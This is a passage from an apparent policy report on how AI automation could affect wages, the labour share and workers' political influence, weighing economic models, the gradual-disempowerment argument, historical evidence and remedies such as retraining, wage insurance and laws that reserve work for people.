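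He proves that AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. People might keep some supplementary work to themselves, because it is not worth the computing. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing needed to replace one of them, and *A* turns computing into output. (Restrepo lets *c* differ between skills.) Each worker earns *Ac*, which is the wage ceiling again.

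Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive, so a better computer makes the person using it more valuable. In the long run of Restrepo's model, their outputs simply add together, so another data centre doesn't raise anyone's wage. Labour's share of income is *cH*/(*Q* + *cH*), where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *cH* is the computing power needed to replace all its workers. If the two were equal, half of income would go to people. If *Q* were 99 times *cH*, the share would be 1 percent, and it would keep falling towards zero as computing power grew.

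Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages stay at least as high as they were before AGI. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so if they earn more outside it, they must be better off than before. He accepts that the argument weakens if the zone also needs land or other scarce resources, because the AI economy would bid up their price. Even then, he argues, wages and returns to land combined would still rise.

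Restrepo's result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's, in which workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay. The results differ mostly because Restrepo's starting point is a "pre-AGI" economy with no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers without any machines would earn 0.5 units, the same as they earn after the collapse. In both models, then, AI cannot make workers as a group poorer than they would be without machines, but they could still earn less than they do today, when machines already make their work far more valuable. Thompson and colleagues object similarly, calling the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests.

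The transition to the long run could be gradual or abrupt. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually, and workers move out of each task as AI takes it over. If computing is plentiful and AI's abilities limit automation instead, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Some workers' pay then drops suddenly, while people whose tasks AI cannot yet do may temporarily earn much more.

### Replies from 2026

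The Federal Reserve's research network posted the reply by Thompson and colleagues in May 2026. Another paper from this year, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, responds directly to Restrepo. It argues that output cannot simply grow in step with computing, because AI produces more work than people can check, and unchecked work may look valuable while damaging the economy. Human checkers would then remain a bottleneck, and their pay could rise without limit until AI could do the checking. Until then, retraining would have a clear goal, which is to teach people to check AI's work.

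A falling labour share need not mean falling pay, because the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If workers get 60 percent of $100,000, they earn $60,000. If automation cuts their share to 50 percent but raises output to $140,000, they earn $70,000. Past some point, workers lose more from further cuts in their share than they gain from extra output. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries have not reached that point, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their estimates support optimism about the next stage of automation, but they are less useful for an economy in which AI can do nearly everything, because none of the twelve countries has come close to that.

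*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different method. More AI lowers the labour share whenever AI can replace people fairly easily, but it lowers wages only when AI can replace them very easily. Between those two points, wages rise while the labour share falls. If AI keeps getting better at replacing people, the economy could pass through this middle range and reach the point where more AI lowers wages too.

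AI also takes work to produce. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which better AI draws workers from other industries into making AI, and pay rises most for those whose skills AI production needs. Retraining could help people move into this work. But the model assumes that making AI will keep needing people. Korinek and Suh consider the opposite case, in which machines also take over more and more of the research.

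### What retraining changes in these models

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, every worker can do every task and can switch between tasks instantly and at no cost. This amounts to perfect retraining, yet wages still collapse in three of the four scenarios because there are not enough tasks that only people can do.

Retraining matters more in Restrepo's model, because a worker's skills limit which tasks she can do. The most she can earn depends on which of those tasks would take AI the most computing. Suppose AI can do a payroll clerk's work for $5 an hour, while assisting a dentist would cost $40 an hour in robots and computing. Training as a dental assistant would raise the clerk's maximum pay from $5 to $40 an hour, and the increase would cover the cost of almost any course.

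Retraining doesn't change what AI costs. If robots later bring the cost of assisting a dentist down to $15 an hour, the ceiling on every dental assistant's wage falls to $15, however good their training was. A former clerk who retrains as a dental assistant may also never earn the current ceiling of $40. If thousands of other clerks train for the same job, competition among them will push the wage down. Restrepo argues that some work may stay human because so many people do it for so little pay that automating it is not worth the computing power.

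Korinek and Suh also modeled workers with different skill levels. In that version, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earned ever more, while automation sharply cut the value of most people's work. Retraining could bring more people into that group only if courses could teach what its members do. Courses can plausibly teach nursing or electrical work, but they are much less likely to teach whatever makes someone a leading surgeon.

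Retraining would probably help most if AI advances unevenly, taking over some tasks but not others. Firms then need people for the remaining tasks and will pay extra for them. Retraining a worker for those tasks raises her pay and also lets the economy produce more, so it is less likely to put someone else out of work. The premium lasts only until AI can do the new task too, so a course pays off only if the worker recovers its cost before then.

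## Whether people who are no longer needed as workers lose power

Under the wage models in the previous section, people could earn more than they do now even if the economy hardly depended on their work. They might still lose influence over companies and governments, which have to take into account that workers can strike, taxpayers can resist a tax and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this influence gradually as AI takes over their work, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

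### How people could lose influence

Their argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is deliberate control, as when people vote, sue or boycott a company. Another, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems depend on people. People in rich countries can buy coffee almost anywhere because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers have wages to spend. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, so businesses that ignored what people want would soon have few buyers.

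Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and most of what they do relies on people complying without force. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, so he can't treat their families too badly. Culture depends on people because ideas and customs have always needed human followers to spread, so beliefs that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out.

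AI could end institutions' dependence on people in small steps, without anyone intending the overall result. A firm replaces its payroll clerks because software is cheaper, and its competitors do the same to survive. It then lets AI choose suppliers and investments because AI decides faster. The government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages. It buys autonomous weapons because rival states have them, and then needs fewer soldiers who might refuse an order. AI systems write more of the songs, news and advice that people see, so an idea can spread without doing its human audience any good.

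Losing power in one area makes people more likely to lose it in others. A company that earns large profits without workers can spend part of them on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and weaken laws that protect people elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future. They think this could lead to extinction, because an economy run by AI might put resources that people need, such as land and energy, to other uses. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent the loss of control.

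Other researchers think this danger is less likely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to deserve attention, and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and freedom.

The early steps of the argument are easier to accept, because firms already replace workers to save money. The later steps require governments to keep giving in to competitive pressure after their citizens have started to object. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work only temporarily, because the limits would cost money, companies would look for ways around them, and countries without them would grow faster. They accept that international coordination could change this.

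### Richer, but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative disempowerment. In the absolute case, people struggle to get food, housing or energy even though the economy is rich. In the relative case, they may live better than people do today but have less and less influence over what happens.

Suppose people direct $30 trillion of spending in a $33 trillion economy. Some decades later, they direct $90 trillion in a $900 trillion economy, and AI systems direct the rest. People are three times as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from about nine-tenths to one-tenth. Economic growth has been high throughout, yet most factories, power stations and research now serve purposes that people did not choose.

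Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing art than ever before but little influence over the countries around them.

People who produce a small share of the world's output can still live well, as the Swiss do with about 1 percent. But other countries gain by trading with the Swiss, and mostly respect their property and borders. People in an AI economy would need similar protection without having much to offer in return.

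Relative loss could also turn into absolute loss. If AI-run companies had nine-tenths of the money, they could outbid households for land and electricity.

### What workers know

Brynjolfsson attributes part of workers' power to their knowledge. What an experienced payroll clerk knows about her firm belongs only to her and leaves with her if she quits. Someone who controls an asset a firm cannot do without can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions. No single person could know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business, so many people have always held this power.

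A clerk has some power because her employer needs what she knows. If software learns it, that power passes to whoever controls the software, because a company can own software, copy it and control it from one place. Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is a situation in which machines have replaced people so thoroughly that those without power have no way to improve their position. A government could still share out the wealth, but the people receiving it would be in a weak position to object if the government stopped.

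He thinks society could avoid the trap by building AI that extends what people can do instead of copying it. A worker who becomes more productive with a tool keeps her bargaining power, because the tool is worth little without her. He sees too little incentive to build such tools, because copying an existing human skill gives engineers a clear target, and managers find it easier to cut a wage bill than to invent a product.

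This explains well why employees lose influence inside firms. Extending the argument to politics relies on the claim that concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power, which is plausible but a matter of degree. Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, notes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the richest tenth of American households hold 59 percent of the country's wealth. American voters still regularly vote their governments out.

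### States that live on oil

Some governments, typically those of oil-producing countries, already get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in the same position. It argues that governments and companies invest in people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by oil gains little from good schools, and one funded by AI companies might gain just as little.

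Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when rich countries' government revenues look more like those of resource states. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

Not everyone in oil states fares badly, however. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, is wrong about Oman when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Each had also had the same ruler since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of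 young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend money on their people to stay in power.

Norway did better still. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its national fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote. They also cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Other political scientists, including Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, have studied countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to lead to dictatorship.

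So for countries that are already democratic, the comparison with oil is less alarming than it first seems. Drago and Laine reply that AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to pump the oil and guard their rulers. In 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income and helped bring him down. A state with AI-run industry and AI-controlled weapons would be less vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

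AI may be less like oil in another respect, because companies can build rival AI systems and undercut each other, but nobody can create a rival oilfield. If they do, most of the gains will go to customers, leaving neither governments nor AI companies with large profits to live on. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Barr as saying in November that AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" if competition continues. He also thinks it might not, because advanced AI takes enormous amounts of computing power and the leading companies can use their own AI to develop the next version faster.

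### Why the first to lose may have few allies

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) explain why people who see their influence shrinking might not resist together. When image generators improved in 2022, some artists called for action at once, while others thought the threat was exaggerated and waited. A year later, the tools were good enough to take away many artists' income. People in other occupations, who might be next, had little reason to help because they did not yet feel threatened.

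Park and Tegmark model this mathematically. One movement wants to restrict AI to uses that help people work, and the other wants no such limits. They fight a series of battles, each between one group from each side. The side that wins a battle pushes the front line forward by one group, and the fighting ends when one side has no groups left. If the first movement has *m* groups, the second has *n*, and the second is *s* times as strong overall, the first movement's odds of winning each battle are *n* to *sm*.

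The table gives an example in which the movement against limits is twice as strong and has four groups.

| Groups in the movement for limits | Odds in each battle | Chance of winning overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 to 1 in its favour | 52% |
| 2 | Even | 33% |
| 4 | 2 to 1 against | 6% |

A united movement has no one in reserve if it loses the first battle, but it still does far better than a divided one because it meets each opponent at full strength.

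Each group must then decide whether uniting is worth the cost. It is worthwhile if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *V* > *c*

where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the chances of winning with and without unity, *V* is what winning is worth to the group's members, and *c* is the cost of joining. In the example, unity raises the chance of winning by 46 percentage points. To an accountant who believes that limits on AI would save her $100,000 in future pay, joining is worth about $46,000. If she thinks the danger to her own job is small and puts the figure at $10,000, joining is worth only $4,600. If it costs $5,000, she stays out, even though she may be wrong about the danger.

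The evidence about artists is anecdotal, but the payroll data described earlier suggest a similar split between young and older workers in exposed jobs. The older workers have the most experience and probably the most influence with employers, and so far they have had little reason to complain. The model oversimplifies, though, by treating people as members of one movement or the other, when most workers are also customers who gain when AI makes things cheaper.

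### Did work win people the vote?

Kulveit and colleagues use history to argue that governments serve people because they need them. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the taxes and soldiers they needed for war, and gave them some rights in return. They also argue that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because those states needed educated workers and had to invest in their people.

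Belgian workers used their economic weight to win the vote. In 1893, a general strike pushed parliament into giving the vote to all men over 25, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Another general strike in 1902 failed to end the extra votes, and men got equal votes only in 1919, after the First World War.

Fear of violence mattered too. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Western Europe extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that governments built public schools after internal conflicts more to teach people to obey than to supply the economy with skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite her work, but it fits this explanation better than theirs. Bismarck introduced compulsory health insurance in Germany in 1883 partly to win industrial workers away from the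 socialists. Party rivalry also played a part. British Conservatives gave many urban workers the vote in 1867 partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals.

If people won their rights by threatening revolt, they might keep some power without jobs, because unemployed people can still riot. But revolts have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that protection too.

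People who did little paid work have also gained and kept political power. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when few married women had paid jobs, though households and farms depended on their unpaid work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Pensioners may have this power because they used to work and most of their relatives still do. No democracy has yet had to support a majority that employers did not need.

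The end of conscription is a partial test of whether people lose power when their government no longer needs them for something. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither government took away voting rights in response, and the United States kept the voting age of 18 it had adopted in 1971. However, both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

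The history supports the claim that being needed as workers helped people win rights, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they would lose those rights once nobody needed their work. Established rich democracies have rarely collapsed, but they have all needed workers, so their record can't show whether they would survive if they no longer did.

### Could people keep their power in other ways?

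In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people would still have the vote and could elect governments that regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections would probably continue, but worry that they would decide less. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them and word laws, and citizens might be unable to follow the advice or the laws. A government that didn't need people's work or taxes would also lose less by ignoring them.

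Governments that ignore voters risk losing office. A defeated government leaves because officials, judges and soldiers accept the result. If AI took over much of their work, the value of a vote would depend on whose instructions the AI followed. An AI system built to obey the constitution might be harder to use for a coup than a loyal general, while one that obeyed only the president would be easier to use. Whether people lost power would therefore depend on who controlled AI as well as on how many people had jobs.

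Owning AI companies could replace wages as a source of income and influence for people who lose their jobs. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and pay damages, and the law would require it to have identifiable human owners.

But most people own very little wealth now. Barr notes that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth. If all income came from wealth in proportion to today's holdings, that half would receive less than 3 percent of national income. The poorest fifth alone gets that much today.

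Even large owners can lose influence when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to the entrepreneurs who built new industries. Owners' influence also depends on a state that enforces their property rights and on their understanding of what their companies are doing. Someone who owns shares in an AI-run company might collect dividends for years without any real say in its decisions.

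Redistribution could give everyone an income, but it would also make people more dependent on the state. Today a government needs its citizens' taxes, and they can resist paying. If it taxed AI companies and sent everyone a cheque, it would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would rely entirely on politics once the economy no longer needed them. Pensions suggest that the danger is smaller where recipients vote in large numbers and regard the money as theirs by right. The next section discusses how a country could pay people on terms that a later government could not easily withdraw.

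Finally, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could be represented by AI delegates that understand their interests and can keep up with fast-moving markets and negotiations. A cleaner could have an agent read every clause of a tenancy agreement or respond to a planning proposal, help that only wealthy people can easily arrange now. But Barr warns that people with the most advanced and expensive AI might do better than those with basic versions.

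A delegate also cannot create bargaining power that its owner does not have. If an employer can replace a payroll clerk with software, even an excellent negotiator will not get her much more than the software costs. Delegates would help most where people still have something to withhold, such as a vote, a signature or their business as customers.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

The US midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that votes can still affect AI policy. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027.

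Observers disagree about how much AI influenced the elections. Reuters reported that they "swung partly on a backlash" to the rapid expansion of AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well. According to the article, strong AI laws had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign them.

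The result counts somewhat against Park and Tegmark's prediction. Most voters had not lost a job to AI, but many still seem to have cared about the issue. Worries about electricity bills and children can unite people whose jobs are at risk at different times.

However, most of these voters had jobs or depended on someone who did, and companies and the government still needed their labour, taxes and spending. The elections therefore show that people can act through politics while they are still economically needed, but not that votes would be enough without work.

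### The falling labour share

The labour share, the portion of an economy's income that goes to workers, is the closest regular measure of how much the economy depends on them, although it measures income, not influence. It is at a record low in the United States. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 employee compensation, including benefits, made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production.

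Several measures exist, and they give different levels.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income | At least half in every year since 1929 | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour share in businesses other than farms | 66.2% at the end of 1960 | 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Labour share as Autor and Kausik report it | 67.8% in 1987 | 58.4% in 2019 |

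The second row uses the series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point of national income is worth $330 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 per worker.

AI cannot explain most of this fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the business series since 1947, which has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. At least nine points of the 13.4-point fall since 1960 therefore happened well before ChatGPT appeared. Autor and Kausik report a similar fall between 1987 and 2019. These declines conflict with Kulveit and colleagues' description of the American labour share as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century.

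Economists disagree about why workers' share of economic output has fallen. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income. Recording changes can lower the measured share without anyone's position changing. For example, if a dentist sets up a company and takes her earnings as profit instead of salary, they count as capital income instead of labour income.

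More recent falls have several possible causes too. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains and record profit margins mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost cutting and investment (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Phillips notes that workers' bargaining position has also worsened since the pandemic, when employers were short of staff.

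AI may still be responsible for part of the latest drop in the labour share. It can lower the share without replacing anyone, because heavy spending on data centres raises the profits of the companies that supply them. Employers have also hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. But Barr said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, so it is hard to attribute more than a small part of the total fall to AI doing people's work.

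*What is Work For?* (2026) cites evidence that earlier waves of technology also reduced labour's share of income while capital's share grew. American workers therefore enter the AI era in a weaker position than their grandparents were in. Daco sees no reason why labour's share should stop falling at 50 percent. Autor and Kausik warn that concentrated wealth could increase political risks like those in resource-rich states, even if further automation raises average wages, as they expect.

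### What retraining can protect

Retraining protects people's influence only if it moves them into work that companies and governments can't do without. If AI can run a payroll but can't repair a substation, a clerk who becomes an electrician joins a group whose strike could stop trains and data centres. Each new electrician makes the others slightly easier to replace, but also shares the group's influence among more households. If only 5 percent of people did all the indispensable work, they would be very powerful, and everyone else would depend on the goodwill of both those workers and the government.

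If AI eventually does nearly everything, retraining can only delay the loss of this influence. The delay could still be valuable. Norway already had a working democracy when its oil money arrived, and workers can similarly press for ownership, legal rights and limits on AI before employers and governments stop needing them. Retraining would help if it kept enough people needed for long enough to win those things. Based on the evidence in earlier sections, the programmes with large gains have been too small to do that, and the large programmes have mostly had small gains.

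Funding for retraining also depends on people being worth training. Employers help pay for Year Up because they want its interns, and Denmark's degrees for injured workers paid for themselves through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, and to put the money into AI instead. Support for retraining could therefore shrink well before AI can do the work. So far, funding has grown instead, as the launch of RAISE US shows.

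Retraining could also make a loss of influence easier to overlook. In Park and Tegmark's model, people join forces when they believe the threat will reach them. A well-advertised retraining scheme might persuade accountants that clerks are coping and that accountants would cope too. Nobody has measured whether retraining schemes have this effect. AI was prominent in the midterms only a few months after RAISE US began.

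To detect a loss of power, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from that of ordinary capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Governments could also publish how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages, and researchers could track whether strikes still win concessions. Figures on how many trainees find jobs would not show this loss of power.

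## What protects workers where retraining does not

Governments have other ways to help people who lose work to AI. Some of these, such as monthly payments, can protect people's income without keeping them hard to replace or otherwise influential.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts American proposals into four groups. The table gives some of its examples and the results of the two tests for each group.

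| Approach | Examples | Protects income? | Keeps people hard to replace or influential? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow automation | Laws that reserve certain jobs or decisions for people | Yes, for people in those jobs | Yes, while the laws last |
| Steer employers and workers | Taxes and public purchasing that favour AI tools for workers; recruiting nurses and builders | Indirectly | Yes, if it works |
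| Strengthen the safety net | Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, training | Yes | Rarely, except through training for work that AI cannot do |
| Rethink paid work | A shorter week, public wealth funds, guaranteed income | Possibly | It depends on who controls the wealth |

Brookings counts training as part of the safety net, and cautions that training does not by itself produce good jobs.

### Wage insurance

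The United States ran a wage insurance scheme as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could claim, without retraining, up to half the difference between their old and new pay for two years. From 2011, the scheme paid each worker at most $10,000 in total and excluded jobs paying more than $50,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses records on 76,500 people who lost jobs at about 1,000 firms to compare workers who were just over 50 at the time with workers who were just under. The two groups had similar earnings before the layoff, so a sudden difference in employment at 50 should come from something that changes at that age. Workers became eligible for wage insurance at 50, but disability benefits also become easier to get then, which draws some people out of work. The paper therefore measures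 the same difference among workers whose plants had been refused trade aid, who faced the looser disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Subtracting their result isolates the effect of the insurance.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and the gap closed after four. Over those four years they earned over $18,000 (26 percent) more, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner, since they spent nearly four months less out of work in total. They were no more likely to change industry or move house, and their new jobs were no worse. The effects were similar for men and women, across education levels, and in areas with high and low unemployment.

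The scheme also paid for itself. The government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded the cost of the insurance, even without counting any savings on disability payments.

That result may not carry over to other schemes. Workers under 50 could get free training and extended benefits, so some of them were probably in training while the older workers were already earning. A scheme for workers who could not get extended benefits would save less money. Hyman and colleagues simulated less generous benefits and concluded that their findings would still hold. They also focused on workers who were likely to have heard of the insurance, and the effects were larger for those more likely to use it.

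Over a longer period, wage insurance seems to do about as well as training. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) followed 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. About 30 percent of those aged 50 to 54 used the insurance, while most of those aged 45 to 49 trained instead. The older group had higher employment for three years. After that, its employment was the same or slightly lower, and its earnings were slightly lower relative to its old pay. For a worker ten years from retirement, a similar result without a year in class is a good reason to prefer the insurance. But the insurance did not lead to the better-paid work that some supporters had hoped for.

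Foreign schemes helped less than the American one. Canada tested a more generous subsidy in five cities, covering 75 percent of lost pay, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the effects were modest. Germany made people apply before starting their new job, and few took part. More than 40 percent of the eligible workers who found work under the American scheme took longer than 26 weeks, so Canada's deadline would have excluded many of them.

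The forty-year-old whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would have been too young for the American scheme. If she had been fifty, she could have claimed $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second, but her pay would still have been $12,000 a year lower until she retired.

Wage insurance works partly by making people willing to accept lower pay, and it does not make them harder to replace. Suppose the payroll clerk from the first section, who earned $30 an hour, would take no new job that paid less than $26. If the insurance covers half the difference between her old and new pay, a job at $22 is worth $26 to her, and an employer who knows this could offer $22. Wages did not fall in the American study, but few people in any local job market had the insurance. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, warns that employers might cut their offers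 if the scheme were much larger. The insurance also pays nothing to people who cannot find a job.

### What insurance for everyone might cost

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance expire in 2022, so it takes no new applicants. Several groups now want wage insurance that covers people regardless of why they lost their jobs. Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes a federal scheme to help mid-career and older workers. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by Brookings in autumn 2026, details and costs a plan to protect workers from disruption by AI. Litan, an economist, was already proposing insurance for displaced workers' earnings in 1986.

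Wage insurance would probably cost a few billion dollars a year. About 1.1 million Americans a year lose a job they have held for at least three years. If two-thirds find work and half of those earn less than before, about 370,000 people a year would qualify. If all of them received the old scheme's maximum of $10,000, the cost would be $3.7 billion a year before any savings. An earlier Brookings plan, which would have paid half the lost wages, up to $10,000 a year, for two years, would have cost an estimated $3.5 billion a year in 2005, or about $6 billion in today's money.

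These sums are small for a federal government that spends trillions, but they are based on an ordinary labour market. If AI tripled the number of layoffs, the cost would triple, and the savings might shrink because fewer people could find any job quickly.

### Who the safety net misses

The strongest sign of AI's effect in American payroll data is that firms hire fewer people aged 22 to 25 into jobs exposed to it. Wage insurance would not help those who are not hired, because they have no lost wage to insure. Unemployment insurance might not help them either, because claimants generally need about a year of sufficient earnings, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Contractors are often excluded as well.

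Third Way wants a national minimum for unemployment benefits, with payments that expand automatically when layoffs rise. *Resilient by Design* proposes two stages of support. People displaced by AI would first get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, an income guarantee would take over, with less pressure on people to find jobs that did not exist.

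The record of US aid for workers displaced by trade suggests that rules about who qualifies can matter more than what a programme offers. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, a paper for the think tank Equitable Growth, reports that officials approved none of the first 26 petitions over more than six years. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, then fell below 15 percent under President Reagan. Competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

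Leibenluft, a former budget official in the Biden administration, concludes that governments should worry less about helping the wrong people. He would raise support for all displaced workers, whatever the reason they lost their jobs, and add extra help for those whom AI hits hardest. Officials would have to approve aid within a fixed number of days, and people in high-risk occupations would qualify automatically. Some help could start before the layoff. Taxes on those who profit most from AI could pay for a fund that grows with the number of people displaced. In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will take does not justify waiting.

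Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, object that earlier programmes did little for the people they were meant to help, raised costs for everyone else and could leave millions idle. The 2012 study of trade aid partly supports them, since it estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. But Hyman's later study found that the same programme raised earnings, and wage insurance got people back to work sooner. The objection is stronger against long-term payments to people out of work than against wage insurance, which only people with jobs can claim.

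### Training law and the right to retraining

American law helps displaced workers get training but does not guarantee it. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave states about $1.1 billion for displaced workers under the 2014 workforce act, or roughly $1,000 for each American who loses a long-held job in a typical year. Starting in July 2026, a 2025 law lets Pell grants pay for courses of 8 to 15 weeks. To qualify, a course must place at least 70 percent of its graduates in jobs, but without a control group, that rate shows little about whether the course helped them.

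Other countries spend more than the United States on training and other help for jobseekers. Before the pandemic, Denmark spent nearly 2 percent of its national income on it, while the United States spent about 0.1 percent. Danish employers can lay people off fairly easily, but workers get generous benefits and help to find new work. France gives most workers €500 a year to spend on approved courses, up to a total of €5,000. Sweden has gone further since 2022, paying mid-career workers up to 80 percent of their wages, within a limit, for as much as 44 weeks of study. These payments replace part of the wages workers lose while studying, which are the largest cost of retraining.

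New Jersey legislators have introduced more bills proposing a "right to retraining" than legislators in any other US state, according to Brookings. A federal version predates the pandemic but is not advancing. There is no evidence yet on how such a right would affect pay or jobs.

The effect of a right to retraining would depend heavily on who pays. Suppose the payroll clerk costs her firm $60,000 a year and the software that replaces her costs $20,000. If the law made the firm buy her an $8,000 course, the firm would recover the money in about ten weeks. She would get a decent short course, but the requirement would hardly slow automation. A right to retraining also cannot create good courses or vacancies where there are none.

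The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* cites a survey in which 82 percent of workers said their organisations had not taught them to use AI tools. It also calls for rigorous testing of new training proposals.

### Slowing and steering automation

Some states have started to reserve work for people. In 2025, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California requires human judgement in certain health insurance decisions, and several other states have passed similar laws. Legislators elsewhere want employers to assess how automation would affect workers before adopting it. Another Brookings article argues that some jobs, such as care, should stay with people.

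These laws make people harder to replace, but that does not guarantee good pay. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949. The ban keeps petrol station attendants in work, but their pay is low because almost anyone can do the job. The new laws protect trained professionals, who should earn more, but there is no evidence yet on how many jobs they save. The laws also make services more expensive than they would be with AI, and a later legislature can repeal them.

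Anthropic, which sells AI systems, said in a June 2026 economic policy framework that if disruption outran the economy's ability to adapt, it would support rules and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers. The rules would have to cover every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Countries that acted alone would face a similar problem.

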